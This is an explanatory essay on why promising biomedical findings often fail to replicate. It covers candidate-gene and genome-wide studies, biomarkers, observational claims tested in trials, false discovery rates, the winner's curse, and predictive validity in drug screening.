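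Another reply is that the new laboratory used different materials or conditions. Reid gives a plausible example in *Bugs and Features in Fruit Flies*. The microbes in fruit flies affect their immunity, and flies in different laboratories may carry different microbes. A team could therefore copy every step of an experiment on immunity and get a different result, and until recently nobody would have known why. Some differences are hard to trace to a single cause. *Data Analysis Planning and Reporting for Confirmatory Multi‐Lab Preclinical Trials* (2026) cites a study in which results varied more between laboratories than between mice from different breeding sites.

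In the cancer project, success had no consistent link with whether the original authors had shared their materials. At Bayer, failures occurred among exact copies of published experiments as well as adapted versions. The Brazilian project allows a more direct test of whether ordinary differences between laboratories explain such failures, because several laboratories repeated the same experiment. If those differences were the whole explanation, the original result should differ from the repeats about as much as the repeats differ from one another. It differed more, by a median factor of 1.21. The gap was clearest in the maze experiments, at 1.55, and too small to distinguish from chance in the MTT and RT-PCR experiments. Laboratory conditions do matter, but something else also affected the published results, at least in the maze experiments.

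Even when this reply is correct, a finding that holds only under particular conditions is less useful for developing a drug. If blocking E reduces scarring only in mice with one set of gut microbes, the finding may be true and scientifically interesting, but it is less likely to extend to patients, who differ from one another far more than laboratory mice do.

Critics also argue that a repeat may be too small to detect a real effect. The cancer project calculated that, given the size of its repeats, about 87% should have found a significant effect in the same direction if the original estimates had been right. Only 43% did. In Brazil, the unexpected scatter made low power a bigger problem, but even among the 35 experiments with adequate power, the share with a significant effect rose only from 20% to 26%.

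These calculations assume that the true effect is as large as the published one. An experiment with a 95% chance of detecting the published effect would detect one half as large only about 44% of the time, so some of the failed repeats probably missed effects that were real but smaller than reported. In the cancer and Brazilian projects together, 135 of 142 effects were smaller the second time. Low power in the repeats can't explain that, because a small experiment is about as likely to underestimate an effect as to overestimate it.

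## What share of biological hypotheses survive thorough testing?

In the few areas where researchers have gone back and tested a whole class of hypotheses, the share that survived ranges from none to about 95%. Findings that had already passed a demanding test did much better than ideas based on small or uncontrolled studies, which mostly did badly.

These figures differ from replication rates, such as the 10% to 45% for laboratory experiments, because a result can replicate even if the hypothesis behind it is false. People who take vitamin E may have fewer heart attacks in survey after survey even if the vitamin isn't the reason.

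Survival is also harder to count. Nobody keeps a register of hypotheses, and many never get beyond a grant application or the last paragraph of a paper. Few of the published ones get a test that could settle them. Even among the major claims about fruit-fly immunity, about a quarter were still untested. Supporters may also revise a hypothesis after a bad result, as some did with the amyloid hypothesis, which can make it unclear when it has failed.

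The best evidence comes from cases where a new method or a very large dataset let researchers test many similar hypotheses together.

### Candidate genes

In the 1990s, reading DNA was expensive, so geneticists who wanted to explain a common disease had to guess which genes mattered. They checked whether one variant of the gene they chose, called a candidate gene, was more common in patients than in healthy people. For depression, an obvious candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants block.

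Hirschhorn and colleagues (2002), in *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies*, found more than 600 reported associations between common gene variants and diseases. Of the 166 that had been studied three or more times, only 6 (4%) had been consistently replicated, which according to *Genetics in psychiatry* meant that at least 75% of the follow-up studies were positive. The most consistent findings included the gene APOE in Alzheimer's disease and F5 in deep vein thrombosis.

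Small effects are unlikely to meet that standard, because most studies of a few hundred people would miss them. Well over half of the other 160 associations had been found again at least once, which could mean that some were real or that chance had produced the same result again. *Genetics in psychiatry* also describes a later analysis that pooled 301 studies of 25 associations and found support for 8, about a third. The effects were small. Two of the eight concerned schizophrenia, and those variants raised the odds of the disease by an estimated 12% and 7%. Much larger studies have since failed to support the candidate gene hypotheses for schizophrenia, so even a third may be too high.

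Candidate genes for depression received the most thorough test. Researchers published more than 1,500 studies of variants in over 200 of these genes, with conflicting results, according to *Major Depressive Disorder*. In 2019 a team of geneticists took the 18 genes that others had studied at least ten times and tested them in data on about 620,000 people. For 16 of them, earlier work had concentrated on a single variant. The team registered its plan in advance, used eight measures of depression and set a significance threshold of about 0.003, which was lenient for so many tests.

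Only one variant passed the threshold, on one measure, and each copy of it changed the symptom score by 1.7%. With more than 100 tests, one such result could easily be luck. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes were. One of them, DRD2, was linked to depression in one dataset but not in the other.

The best-known claim in the field was that stressful events are more likely to cause depression in people with a short version of the serotonin transporter gene. By 2018, more than 8,000 papers had cited the study that first reported this. In the new data, sexual or physical abuse in childhood raised the odds of depression by about 66%, and the short version made no detectable difference to the size of that increase.

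The team ran simulations to test an argument from defenders of candidate genes, who had said that very large studies measure depression too crudely to detect these genes' effects. Even if a coin toss had decided half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records, the data would almost certainly have revealed effects as large as those the earlier, smaller studies could detect. *Major Depressive Disorder* quotes a panel of the US National Institute of Mental Health that recommended abandoning candidate gene studies in psychiatry.

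### Why genome-wide studies hold up better

A genome-wide association study tests millions of variants across all the chromosomes, without first guessing which ones matter, and reports those that are more common in people with the disease. If a million variants had no effect and the significance threshold were 0.05, about 50,000 would pass by luck. Geneticists therefore use a threshold of 0.00000005, which is 0.05 divided by a million. At that level, luck should produce a false hit in only about 1 study in 20.

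A threshold this strict requires very large samples. In a depression study of about 480,000 people, the strongest variant raised the odds of depression by only 4.4%. Even at the ordinary threshold of 0.05, a study would need about 34,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. In a review of 103 studies that tested for interactions between candidate genes and life events or other environmental factors, the median sample was 345 people. Studies of that size had almost no chance of detecting effects this small, so most of their positive findings were probably due to luck or bias.

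In *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals*, O'Sullivan and Ioannidis (2021) tested 6,289 variants from earlier studies of nine traits in the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on about 500,000 people. All the variants had passed the strict threshold for genome-wide significance in the earlier studies, and 85% passed it again with an effect in the same direction. The rate was 95% for measurements such as blood pressure and 58% for diseases. Among the diseases, it was 94% for coronary artery disease, 56% for asthma and 53% for eczema. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis suggest that diagnoses in health records are often inaccurate, and that some of the datasets were too small to detect weak effects. The 6,289 variants represent a smaller number of separate discoveries, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together.

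Other estimates are lower. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* cites replication rates of 76% to 85% in several collections of health records. *LabWAS* replicated 982 of 1,313 variants (75%) linked to laboratory measurements, and attributes most of the failures to low statistical power. *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets* reports that only 40% of reported associations are found again at the genome-wide threshold.

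Low power may explain much of this too. The team that tested the candidate genes for depression also checked the 16 leading genome-wide hits for depression. Only 3 passed, even at a lenient threshold, but only 2 to 7 would be expected to pass if all 16 were real. Low power does not explain the candidate genes' failure, because the effects claimed for them were large enough to be obvious in the same data.

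Candidate gene and genome-wide studies investigated many of the same diseases, so the choice of disease alone can't explain why the first method failed and the second worked. Small samples and loose statistical thresholds were much of the reason candidate gene studies failed. The disease mattered too, because single variants have tiny effects on depression and nobody understood it well enough to guess the right genes. Where one variant has a large effect, as with APOE, small studies could find it.

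A genome-wide hit is also a more modest claim. It means people with a certain variant have the disease slightly more often. It doesn't show which gene the variant acts on, or how that gene contributes to the disease. Any mechanism proposed to explain the hit is a new hypothesis, and the 85% figure doesn't apply to it.

### Biomarkers

Researchers also propose biomarkers to predict who will fall ill, how an illness will progress or which patients will respond to a treatment. In *Comparison of Effect Sizes Associated With Biomarkers*, Ioannidis and Panagiotou (2011) wrote that there were probably more than 100,000 published biomarker studies, but that few markers reach clinical practice. They did not count the markers in use, and dividing such a count by the number of studies would not give a success rate, because many studies may examine the same marker.

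They compared famous results with later ones. They selected 35 associations, each from a paper that had appeared in a leading journal and been cited more than 400 times, and each later covered by a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of all the studies).

In 30 of the 35 cases, the famous paper reported a stronger effect than the largest study of the same association. In three cases it was the largest study, and in two its effect was weaker. The median famous paper had 518 participants and found a 2.5-fold difference in risk. Only 15 of the associations were statistically significant in the largest study, and only 7 of those had a relative risk above 1.37. The most extreme claim linked a high level of the amino acid homocysteine to a 28-fold risk of vascular disease. It came from a study of 150 people, and its confidence interval ran from 3 to 240.

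The larger studies were cited much less, with a median of 79 citations (excluding the three that were also the famous papers), compared with 645 for the famous papers. Someone who judges a biomarker by its most cited paper is therefore likely to see an exaggerated estimate.

Even the 15 confirmed associations aren't necessarily useful to doctors. A marker helps only if it adds to what other tests reveal, and just 7 of the 35 famous papers had adjusted for other biomarkers. Real associations also tend to be weaker than they first appear. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* looked at 256 first reports, from psychiatry, neurology and research on four other diseases, that later meta-analyses had confirmed. Of these reports, 59% had overstated the effect by more than half.

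### Observational claims tested in trials

In an observational study, researchers record what people do and what happens to them, without assigning anyone to a treatment. Many such studies found that people who consumed more vitamin E or beta-carotene had less heart disease or cancer. The link was plausible because both substances are antioxidants, which neutralise molecules that damage cells. But people who take vitamins also tend to smoke less and exercise more, and statisticians can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

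A randomised trial avoids this problem, because chance decides who gets the vitamins. One trial gave 20,536 people at high risk of heart disease either a placebo or a combination of vitamin E, vitamin C and beta-carotene. After about five years, 2,306 people in the vitamin group and 2,312 in the placebo group had suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event. In the vitamin group 1,446 people died, compared with 1,389 in the placebo group, a difference that could be due to chance. Other researchers pooled 47 well-conducted trials of antioxidants, with about 181,000 participants, and found that the supplements raised the risk of death by about 5%.

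Vitamin E also failed to prevent prostate cancer. *Vitamin E and the risk of prostate cancer* describes a trial that assigned 35,533 men to vitamin E, selenium, both or neither. The investigators stopped the pills early but kept following the men. *Vitamin E and prostate cancer* reports that men on vitamin E alone had a 17% higher rate of prostate cancer than men on placebo. The 99% confidence interval ran from 0.4% to 36%, so the harm is uncertain, but a useful benefit is very unlikely.

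Young and Miller (2014), in *Are Medical Articles True on Health, Disease?*, argue that such failures are typical. They cite a 2011 count by Young and Karr of 52 observational claims that had been tested in randomised trials. None held up, and for five, the trials found a significant effect in the opposite direction. They also cite a 2005 analysis by Ioannidis of highly cited medical claims that had been retested. The retests confirmed 19 of the 28 claims from randomised trials (68%), but only 1 of the 6 from observational studies.

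The five observational claims that failed in that analysis had p-values between 0.0001 and 0.015. Young and Miller blame such failures partly on researchers who try many analyses and report the best. That may be part of the explanation, but one would also expect a p-value of 0.0001 if the two groups really did differ for reasons other than the treatment. Neither a stricter p-value threshold nor a larger sample helps with that problem.

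Observational research does better in broader comparisons. Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024), in *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*, combined 34 reviews that compared observational studies with randomised trials on the same medical questions. The estimates differed by about 8% on average, and they broadly agreed in 23 of the reviews. Toews and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

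A small average difference can still hide large errors in both directions. Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, examined 346 meta-analyses of drugs and also found no clear difference on average between randomised and nonrandomised studies. But in 130 of them (38%), the two kinds of study led to different statistical conclusions. Many of those disagreements could be due to chance, but in 54 of the 346 meta-analyses (16%) the gap was too large for that.

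These results are compatible with Young and Karr's zero out of 52. Their claims were all that something had an effect, whereas the broader comparisons also count it as agreement when both kinds of study find no effect. The 52 claims came from only 12 articles, so many of the failures probably weren't independent. Several claims concerned vitamins, which people choose for themselves, often as part of a healthy lifestyle. Doctors prescribe drugs to people who are ill, and the resulting bias can make a drug look worse as well as better. An observational result about a prescribed drug therefore probably deserves more trust than one about a supplement, though it can still be badly wrong.

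### Comparing the survival rates

| Class of hypothesis | Decisive test | Share that survived | How the sample was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common gene variants linked to disease, up to 2002 | At least 75% of follow-up studies positive | 6 of 166 (4%) | Studied three or more times |
| Common gene variants linked to disease | Pooled follow-up studies | 8 of 25 (32%) | Picked for closer analysis |
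| Variants in depression candidate genes | Data on about 620,000 people | None clearly, of 16 | Genes studied ten or more times |
| Genome-wide hits for diseases | UK Biobank | 58% | Traits with two independent studies and over 50 hits |
| Genome-wide hits for measurements | UK Biobank | 95% | As above |
| Famous biomarkers | Significant in the largest study | 15 of 35 (43%) | Over 400 citations and a later meta-analysis |
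| Observational health claims | Randomised trials | 0 of 52 | Claims tested in 12 articles, with no systematic search described |
| Famous observational claims about treatments | Later studies, mainly trials | 1 of 6 (17%) | Highly cited and retested |
| Famous randomised trials | Later studies | 19 of 28 (68%) | Highly cited and retested |
| Major claims about fruit-fly immunity | Later research and some new experiments | 61%, with 24% untested | Nearly all major papers in the field |

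Averaging these rates into a figure for biology as a whole would make little sense, because the tests differ in strictness and the samples weren't drawn at random from all hypotheses. Scientists ran large tests on some classes because they already doubted them, which would make the survival rate too low. Other classes include only claims that had interested enough people to be studied repeatedly, which may make it too high. Hypotheses within a class can also share an assumption. The depression variants all depended on the idea that a single common variant could have a large effect, so they all failed when that turned out to be wrong. Sixteen such failures are much weaker evidence about biology in general than sixteen unrelated ones would be.

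The table supports a rough distinction between exploratory and well-founded hypotheses. Exploratory hypotheses rest on a small study or an uncontrolled comparison, and in most counts between 0% and 20% of them survived. The share rose to between 30% and 45% where the test was more lenient or the claim was already prominent. Well-founded hypotheses have already passed a randomised trial or a very large study with a strict threshold, and roughly 55% to 95% of them survived. The fruit-fly claims also fall in this higher range, although they came from ordinary laboratory work.

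The first observation about enzyme E, that it is unusually active in scarred livers, belongs in the exploratory group. It would still belong there even if ten more laboratories found the same correlation, because none of them would have tested whether the enzyme causes the scarring or the scarring activates the enzyme.

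## Why are promising first results so often false or exaggerated?

There are two main reasons. Researchers test many wrong ideas for every right one, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false positives than true ones. They also follow up the most impressive results, whose size tends to be partly due to luck or bias. Both problems arise even in careful laboratories, and carelessness makes them worse.

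### Counting true and false positives

Suppose laboratories test 1,000 hypotheses like the one about enzyme E, and 50 of them are true, so the prior probability is 5%. Each experiment has a statistical power of 50% and uses the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Hypothesis false | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
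| Total | 72.5 | 927.5 | 1,000 |

Of the 72.5 positive results, 25 are true, or about 34%. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). With π for the prior probability, P for the power and α for the threshold, it is:

PPV = πP / (πP + (1 − π)α)

The numerator counts true positives and the denominator counts all positives. The remaining 66% of positives are false, a share statisticians call the false discovery rate. Someone who thinks p < 0.05 means a 5% chance of being wrong would underestimate that chance by a factor of 13. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, complains that biomedical papers almost never consider what determines this rate.

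The prior has the largest influence on the PPV. If half of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, the same experiments would have a PPV of 91%, and if only 10 were true, it would be 9%. Raising the power from 50% to 80% has a smaller effect, lifting the PPV from 34% to 46%, because the 47.5 false positives remain.

### What a second positive result adds

Suppose other laboratories repeat all the experiments that gave positive results, with the same power and threshold. Half of the 25 true hypotheses (12.5) pass again, but only 5% of the 47.5 false ones (about 2.4) do, so the PPV rises to 84%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argue on similar grounds that even a little replication makes positive findings much more likely to be true. However, half of the true hypotheses that passed the first test fail the second.

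The real gain is usually smaller, because the calculation assumes that errors in the two experiments are independent. Suppose a fifth of the false positives, or 9.5, came from a fault that both laboratories share, such as an antibody that binds to the wrong protein. All of those would test positive again, along with 5% of the other 38. That would leave 11.4 false positives beside the 12.5 true ones, and the PPV would be 52% instead of 84%. A second experiment that uses a different method therefore tests the hypothesis better than an exact copy does.

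### Bias and competing teams

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) adds two complications to the basic formula. The first is bias, which is anything in a study's design, analysis or reporting that produces a positive result where there should be none. Ioannidis represents it by u, the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive.

If u is 10% in the example above, bias adds 2.5 true positives and about 90 false ones, and the PPV falls from 34% to 17%. Larger experiments can't fully fix this. Even if every experiment detected every true effect and chance never produced a false one, bias would still produce positive results for 95 of the 950 false hypotheses. The PPV would be 50 out of 145, or 34% again. For a positive result to be more likely true than false, u has to be smaller than the ratio of true to false hypotheses, here 1 to 19.

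The second complication is competition. Suppose ten teams independently test each of the 1,000 hypotheses, and people hear about a hypothesis only if at least one team gets a positive result. They will hear about nearly all of the 50 true hypotheses, but also about 381 of the false ones, since ten tests of a false hypothesis have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The PPV drops to 12%.

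Ioannidis then chose plausible values for different kinds of research. A positive result from a large, well-run randomised trial of a treatment with an even chance of working had an 85% chance of being true. For most other designs the chance was below 50%, so Ioannidis concluded that most published findings are false.

### Objections to Ioannidis's conclusion

Goodman and Greenland (2007), responding to Ioannidis, agree that false claims are more common than many people suppose, but they call his proof partly circular. In his examples, only designs that started with a prior of 50% or more have a PPV above 50%. They argue that no study can provide more than modest evidence under his model, because it treats all significant results alike and includes a bias term that greatly weakens the evidence even at 10%.

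Their point about significance makes a large difference in the example of 1,000 hypotheses without bias, where a result with p below 0.001 would be true about 83% of the time and one with p between 0.01 and 0.05 only about 23% of the time. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the formulas work with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. A very low p-value also offers little protection against bias, as the vitamin studies showed.

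The bias term, u, is harder to determine. Ioannidis cites many studies that found strong bias in medical research, but he still assumes the values of u in his examples, and his conclusion depends heavily on them.

Goodman and Greenland also reject the claim that findings in "hot" fields are less reliable. They say that more studies produce more false positives but don't raise the proportion of positives that are false. Both sides are right because they are describing different quantities. If the ten teams in the example publish everything, readers will see 250 true positives and 475 false ones, and the PPV is 34% as before. It falls to 12% only for someone who hears that a hypothesis has had a positive result and never learns how many teams got a negative one.

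Another objection is that hypotheses are rarely just true or false. A drug against E might reduce scarring by 40%, 5% or 0.1%. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated fields in which effect sizes vary continuously, and counted a hypothesis as true if its effect exceeded half a standard deviation. The table compares Ioannidis's figures with their results for a field where most effects are small and large ones are rare.

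| Kind of study | Prior | Power | Bias (u) | PPV, Ioannidis | PPV, Neves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, well-run randomised trial | 50% | 80% | 10% | 85% | 76% |
| Pooled analysis of good randomised trials | 67% | 95% | 30% | 85% | 81% |
| Small but well-run early trial | 17% | 20% | 20% | 23% | 22% |
| Large exploratory study of disease risks | 9% | 80% | 30% | 20% | 17% |
| Search through thousands of possible links | 0.1% | 20% | 80% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

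The results barely change, which means that the priors and the bias make the original figures so low, not the division into true and false.

A more serious challenge comes from Jager and Leek, who collected 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of medical journals and estimated from their distribution that only 14% of the significant results were false positives. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* calls this the most promising attempt so far to measure the rate, though it describes problems with the method. *The null hypothesis significance test and the dichotomization of the p-value* cites a similar figure, 13%, for clinical trials alone. *High-throughput analysis suggests differences in journal false discovery rate by subject area*, which used more than 30,000 abstracts, found a higher rate in cancer journals than in general medical ones.

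The estimate for trials is close to the 15% that Ioannidis's model gives for good trials. The disagreement is mainly about other research, where p-values are a poor guide. This method counts a biased finding as real if its p-value is low enough. So nobody has shown that most published medical findings are false, but the claim is plausible for exploratory research that tests hypotheses that were unlikely to begin with, few of which have survived later tests.

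### Applying the formula to drug targets

In *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, Hingorani, Kuan and colleagues (2019) used the same formula to estimate how often laboratory research picks the right target. They considered every pairing of 20,000 human protein-coding genes with 10,000 diseases. If an average of 100 genes contribute to each disease, 1 in 200 of these pairs is causal, so the prior for a pair chosen at random is 0.5%.

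Of 1,000 random pairs, 5 would be causal. With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, experiments would detect 4 of those and give false positives for about 50 of the other 995. The false discovery rate, or the share of positive results that are false, would therefore be 92.6%. Hingorani and colleagues think this high rate is probably a major reason why about 96% of drug projects fail, counting from preclinical development.

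The result depends heavily on the assumed number of causal genes, which nobody knows. If it is 10 per disease, the false discovery rate is 99.2%, and if it is 1,000, the rate is 54%. (The number of diseases makes no difference.)

The original calculation depends just as much on the assumption that researchers pick targets at random, which they don't. Hingorani and colleagues worked backwards from reported success rates of 40% in preclinical development and 10% in trials. They calculated that about 3.3% of the target-disease pairs that companies study in the laboratory are causal, more than six times the share expected if they chose at random. Among drugs that go on to trials, the share is 6.7%. If these figures are right, preclinical work passes 39% of the wrong targets, far more than the 5% in the original calculation. That seems possible, since companies also consider toxicity, dosing and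 the market when deciding whether to proceed, and don't rely on a single significance test.

The 6.7% estimate is probably too low. It assumes that drugs fail in trials only because they have the wrong target, although many fail for other reasons. It also assumes that a useless drug has a 5% chance of succeeding, which would mean that nearly half of all successful drugs don't work. The FDA long required two successful trials, and a useless drug is far less likely to pass both. If useless drugs almost never succeeded, the same 10% success rate would imply that 12.5% of drugs in trials had the right target.

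For similar reasons, Hingorani and colleagues go too far when they say that the industry only marginally outperforms a random pick. They estimate that about 2% of the targets companies try lead to a licensed drug, while 0.5% of random pairs are causal. The industry's rate is four times as high, even though a licensed drug is much harder to achieve than a causal target. Still, even with a prior several times higher than 0.5%, most positive results from one ordinary experiment would be false.

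### The winner's curse

Even when a finding is true, the first estimate of the effect is often too large. Suppose a drug against E really reduces scarring by 10%. A laboratory tests it in so few mice that the result has a standard error of 10 percentage points. About two-thirds of such experiments would find a reduction between 0% and 20%.

To reach statistical significance, the laboratory has to find a reduction of at least 19.6%, about twice the true effect. Only about 17% of such experiments will reach that threshold, and the average reduction among them will be 25%. Every significant result in favour of the drug therefore exaggerates the effect, even though nobody has done anything wrong, a problem known as the winner's curse. With nine times as many mice, about 85% of experiments would reach significance, and the average reduction among those would be 11%.

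*Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes it as a fallacy to infer that an effect must be strong because a small, noisy study detected it. Loken and Gelman named this fallacy "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger". In the small study, an estimate equal to the true effect of 10% could not have been significant, so a reader can learn little about the effect's size from the significant result.

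Studies often have low statistical power. *What has preclinical systematic review ever done for us?* reports an average of 7 animals per group in 3,145 animal studies of stroke, and an estimated power of 45% for that literature. An influential analysis put median power in neuroscience at 21%, though *Power-up* notes that the figure provoked considerable debate. Clinical trials may be no better, as *Finding the right power balance* cites a median of about 13% across 23,551 randomised trials. Part of the reason may be that many treatments have effects too small for even a fairly large trial to detect.

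An exaggerated first estimate also leads researchers to make the next experiment too small. *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science* gives an example in which the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, but an earlier small study reported 1.34. A researcher who believes the earlier study will calculate that 10 people per group are enough for 80% power, when the real power is 19%. The follow-up will probably fail, and if it succeeds, it will exaggerate the effect again.

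The same thing happens between phases of drug development. Companies take a drug into Phase III because its Phase II results were good, and some of those results were good by luck. According to *Perspectives on prevention of type 1 diabetes and heterogeneities*, both theory and trial data, including from rheumatology, show smaller benefits in large Phase III trials than in small Phase II ones. Such a drop is expected even if the drug works and both trials were sound.

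### Selective publication and flexible analysis

If laboratories published all their experiments on the drug against E, a reader could average them and get about 10%, the true reduction. If they publish only the significant reductions, the average is 25% however many experiments the reader finds, and pooling more studies makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Small studies need a large effect to reach significance, so if non-significant results go unpublished, the small studies that are published will tend to report larger effects than big ones. *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions* found this pattern in trials of treatments for mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders. The pattern suggests selective publication but doesn't prove it, because small and large studies may also differ in the patients or animals they use.

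Flexible analysis raises the chance that a single experiment will produce a false positive. A laboratory that tests the drug against E could measure scar tissue under the microscope, collagen in the liver, two enzymes in the blood and the animals' survival. If the drug does nothing and the five measurements are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one will reach p < 0.05. The chance is lower if the measurements tend to move together. If all 1,000 experiments in the first table worked this way, they would produce about 215 false positives. Even if the extra measurements let them detect all 50 true effects, the PPV would be only 19%.

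Ioannidis lists other ways to get the same result, such as leaving out certain patients, looking at subgroups after the fact or changing the definition of the disease. Researchers may sincerely think each choice improves the analysis, but readers usually can't tell how many other analyses they tried. Registering the plan in advance helps with clinical trials, but Ioannidis concedes that this is difficult for exploratory research, where scientists don't yet know what they are looking for.

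Together, these practices can produce an entire literature of false findings. Ioannidis imagines a field that has linked 60 nutrients to 20% to 40% increases in the risk of a tumour, although diet has no effect on it. The published effects would measure only the field's bias, and among such fields, the one with the strongest results would be the most biased. An unusually large effect is therefore sometimes a reason for more suspicion.

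### Choosing the best of many candidates

Selection also misleads when there is no significance test. Suppose a company scores 10,000 compounds in a cell model of liver scarring and picks the one with the highest score. How well should the company expect that compound to work in patients?

The answer depends on ρ, the correlation between a compound's score in the model and its benefit in patients. A correlation of 1 means that the two match perfectly, and 0 means that the score is useless. Assume that scores and benefits together follow a normal distribution (the bell curve in two dimensions), and measure both in standard deviations from the average compound. Then:

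Expected benefit of the top scorer = ρ × expected highest score among N compounds

The highest of 10,000 scores is about 3.85 standard deviations above average. If ρ is 0.2, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 3.85, or about 0.77. The highest of 100 scores is only about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but if ρ is 0.4, the expected benefit is about 1.0. The company therefore does better to test 100 compounds in the better model than 10,000 in the worse one.

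| Compounds tested | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Doubling the correlation (ρ) between compounds' scores and their true benefit doubles the expected benefit of the top scorer, but testing 100 times as many compounds raises it by much less. Testing more compounds also makes the top score overstate the true benefit by more, which is another form of the winner's curse. With ρ at 0.2, the best of 10,000 compounds scores 3.85 standard deviations above average but is on average only 0.77 better.

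Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, call this correlation the model's predictive validity. They asked what share of the compounds that pass a test would succeed in patients when good compounds are rare. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 (say, from 0.4 to 0.5) increased that share more than testing ten times as many compounds. When the correlation was very low, testing more compounds hardly helped.

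Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In one simulation, compounds counted as good if they were in the top tenth for benefit in patients, and each test passed the compounds with the top tenth of scores. A single test whose scores had a correlation of 0.9 with benefit in patients found one good compound for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, found one for every 70, and a smaller share of the compounds they passed were good.

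A second test can do more harm than good if its results closely match those of the first test but poorly match results in patients. Two strains of mice may both respond to a drug because of some feature of mouse livers that people lack. Success in the second strain then looks like confirmation but adds almost no evidence that the drug works in people. Similarly, two laboratories that use the same faulty antibody will confirm each other's mistake.

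The figures in the table above assume a normal distribution, which is doubtful at the extremes. Most compounds probably have no benefit, and a few may have a very large one. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results. A larger problem is that nobody knows ρ for most models, because companies don't test the rejected compounds in people. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues add in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 would take hundreds of compounds. A company can easily measure how many compounds it screens per week, so it may prefer a faster model to a better one.

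### Why cheaper screening did not produce cheaper drugs

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. This is called Eroom's law, after computing's Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. The cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold over the period. Yet the tools of drug discovery improved. Scannell and Bosley cite estimates that advances in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make about 800 times as many compounds per year, and that the cost of screening compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

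They suggest that worse models cancelled out these gains. A good model soon leads to good drugs, and companies then have little reason to keep using it. Models of stomach acid secretion, for example, led to safe and effective ulcer drugs. Researchers move on to diseases without a good treatment, which often lack a good model too. They may keep using a bad model for decades, and Scannell and colleagues give the example of cell lines grown from tumours. The table shows that if the average correlation fell from 0.4 to 0.2, testing 10,000 times as many compounds would only make up the difference.

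The history of antibiotics fits this explanation. According to Scannell and colleagues, testing a few hundred compounds in infected animals in the 1930s was more productive than screening around 10 million compounds against single bacterial proteins in the late 1990s and early 2000s. For hepatitis C, drugs that attack the virus directly were impractical until scientists found a way to make the virus's genetic material copy itself reliably in cultured cells, which gave them a useful model for screening.

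These cases show that predictive validity can matter a great deal, but they don't show that a loss of validity caused most of the decline in productivity. Nobody has measured whether the average model became worse. A rival theory is that companies have already picked the "low-hanging fruit". Critics of that theory, including Scannell and Bosley, object that it is circular because it uses falling productivity as the evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find. Scannell and Bosley's own theory risks the same circularity unless someone can measure validity separately.

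Clinical trial results also suggest that other causes were important. If worse models were the main problem, we would expect many more drugs to fail in people, but a drug's chance of approval fell by only about a third from the 1980s to the 2010s. Over those thirty years, approvals per dollar would have fallen about tenfold at the pace of Eroom's law. Most of the decline must therefore have come from higher spending on each drug that entered trials, and larger, more expensive trials are an obvious possible reason.

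The number of approvals has since recovered somewhat. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. Ringel and others, cited by Scannell and colleagues, attribute part of the improvement since 2010 both to genetics, which helps companies match targets, models and patients, and to their work on rare diseases with simple genetic causes. This would fit the idea that better models matter more than faster screening. But *The predictive validity crisis* (Scannell and Singh, 2025) still puts the cost of an approved drug at 100 times its 1950 level.

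## Which kinds of evidence raise a lead's chances?

Human genetic evidence has the best-measured effect. If natural variation in the gene for a drug's target affects the disease, a programme is about two to three times as likely to get from Phase I to approval. Programmes that use a biomarker to select patients also succeed roughly twice as often, as do programmes for rare diseases. Almost all of these figures are associations found in past programmes, and most programmes with one of these advantages still fail.

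### How a gene variant imitates a drug

Enzyme E is unusually active in scarred livers, but the scarring may activate it. Suppose some people inherit a variant that makes E less active, as a weak E-blocking drug taken for life would. They have had the variant since conception, so scarring cannot have caused it. Parents pass on one of their two copies of a gene at random, so carriers should also eat and drink much like everyone else. If carriers develop less scarring, their less active E is the likely reason.

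Researchers call this method Mendelian randomisation. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* (Daghlas and Gill, 2023) sets out its three main conditions. The variant must be strongly linked to the target's activity. Its link with the disease must not come from something else, such as ancestry or a variant in a neighbouring gene. The variant must also affect the disease only through the target, which is hard to prove because one variant can influence several proteins.

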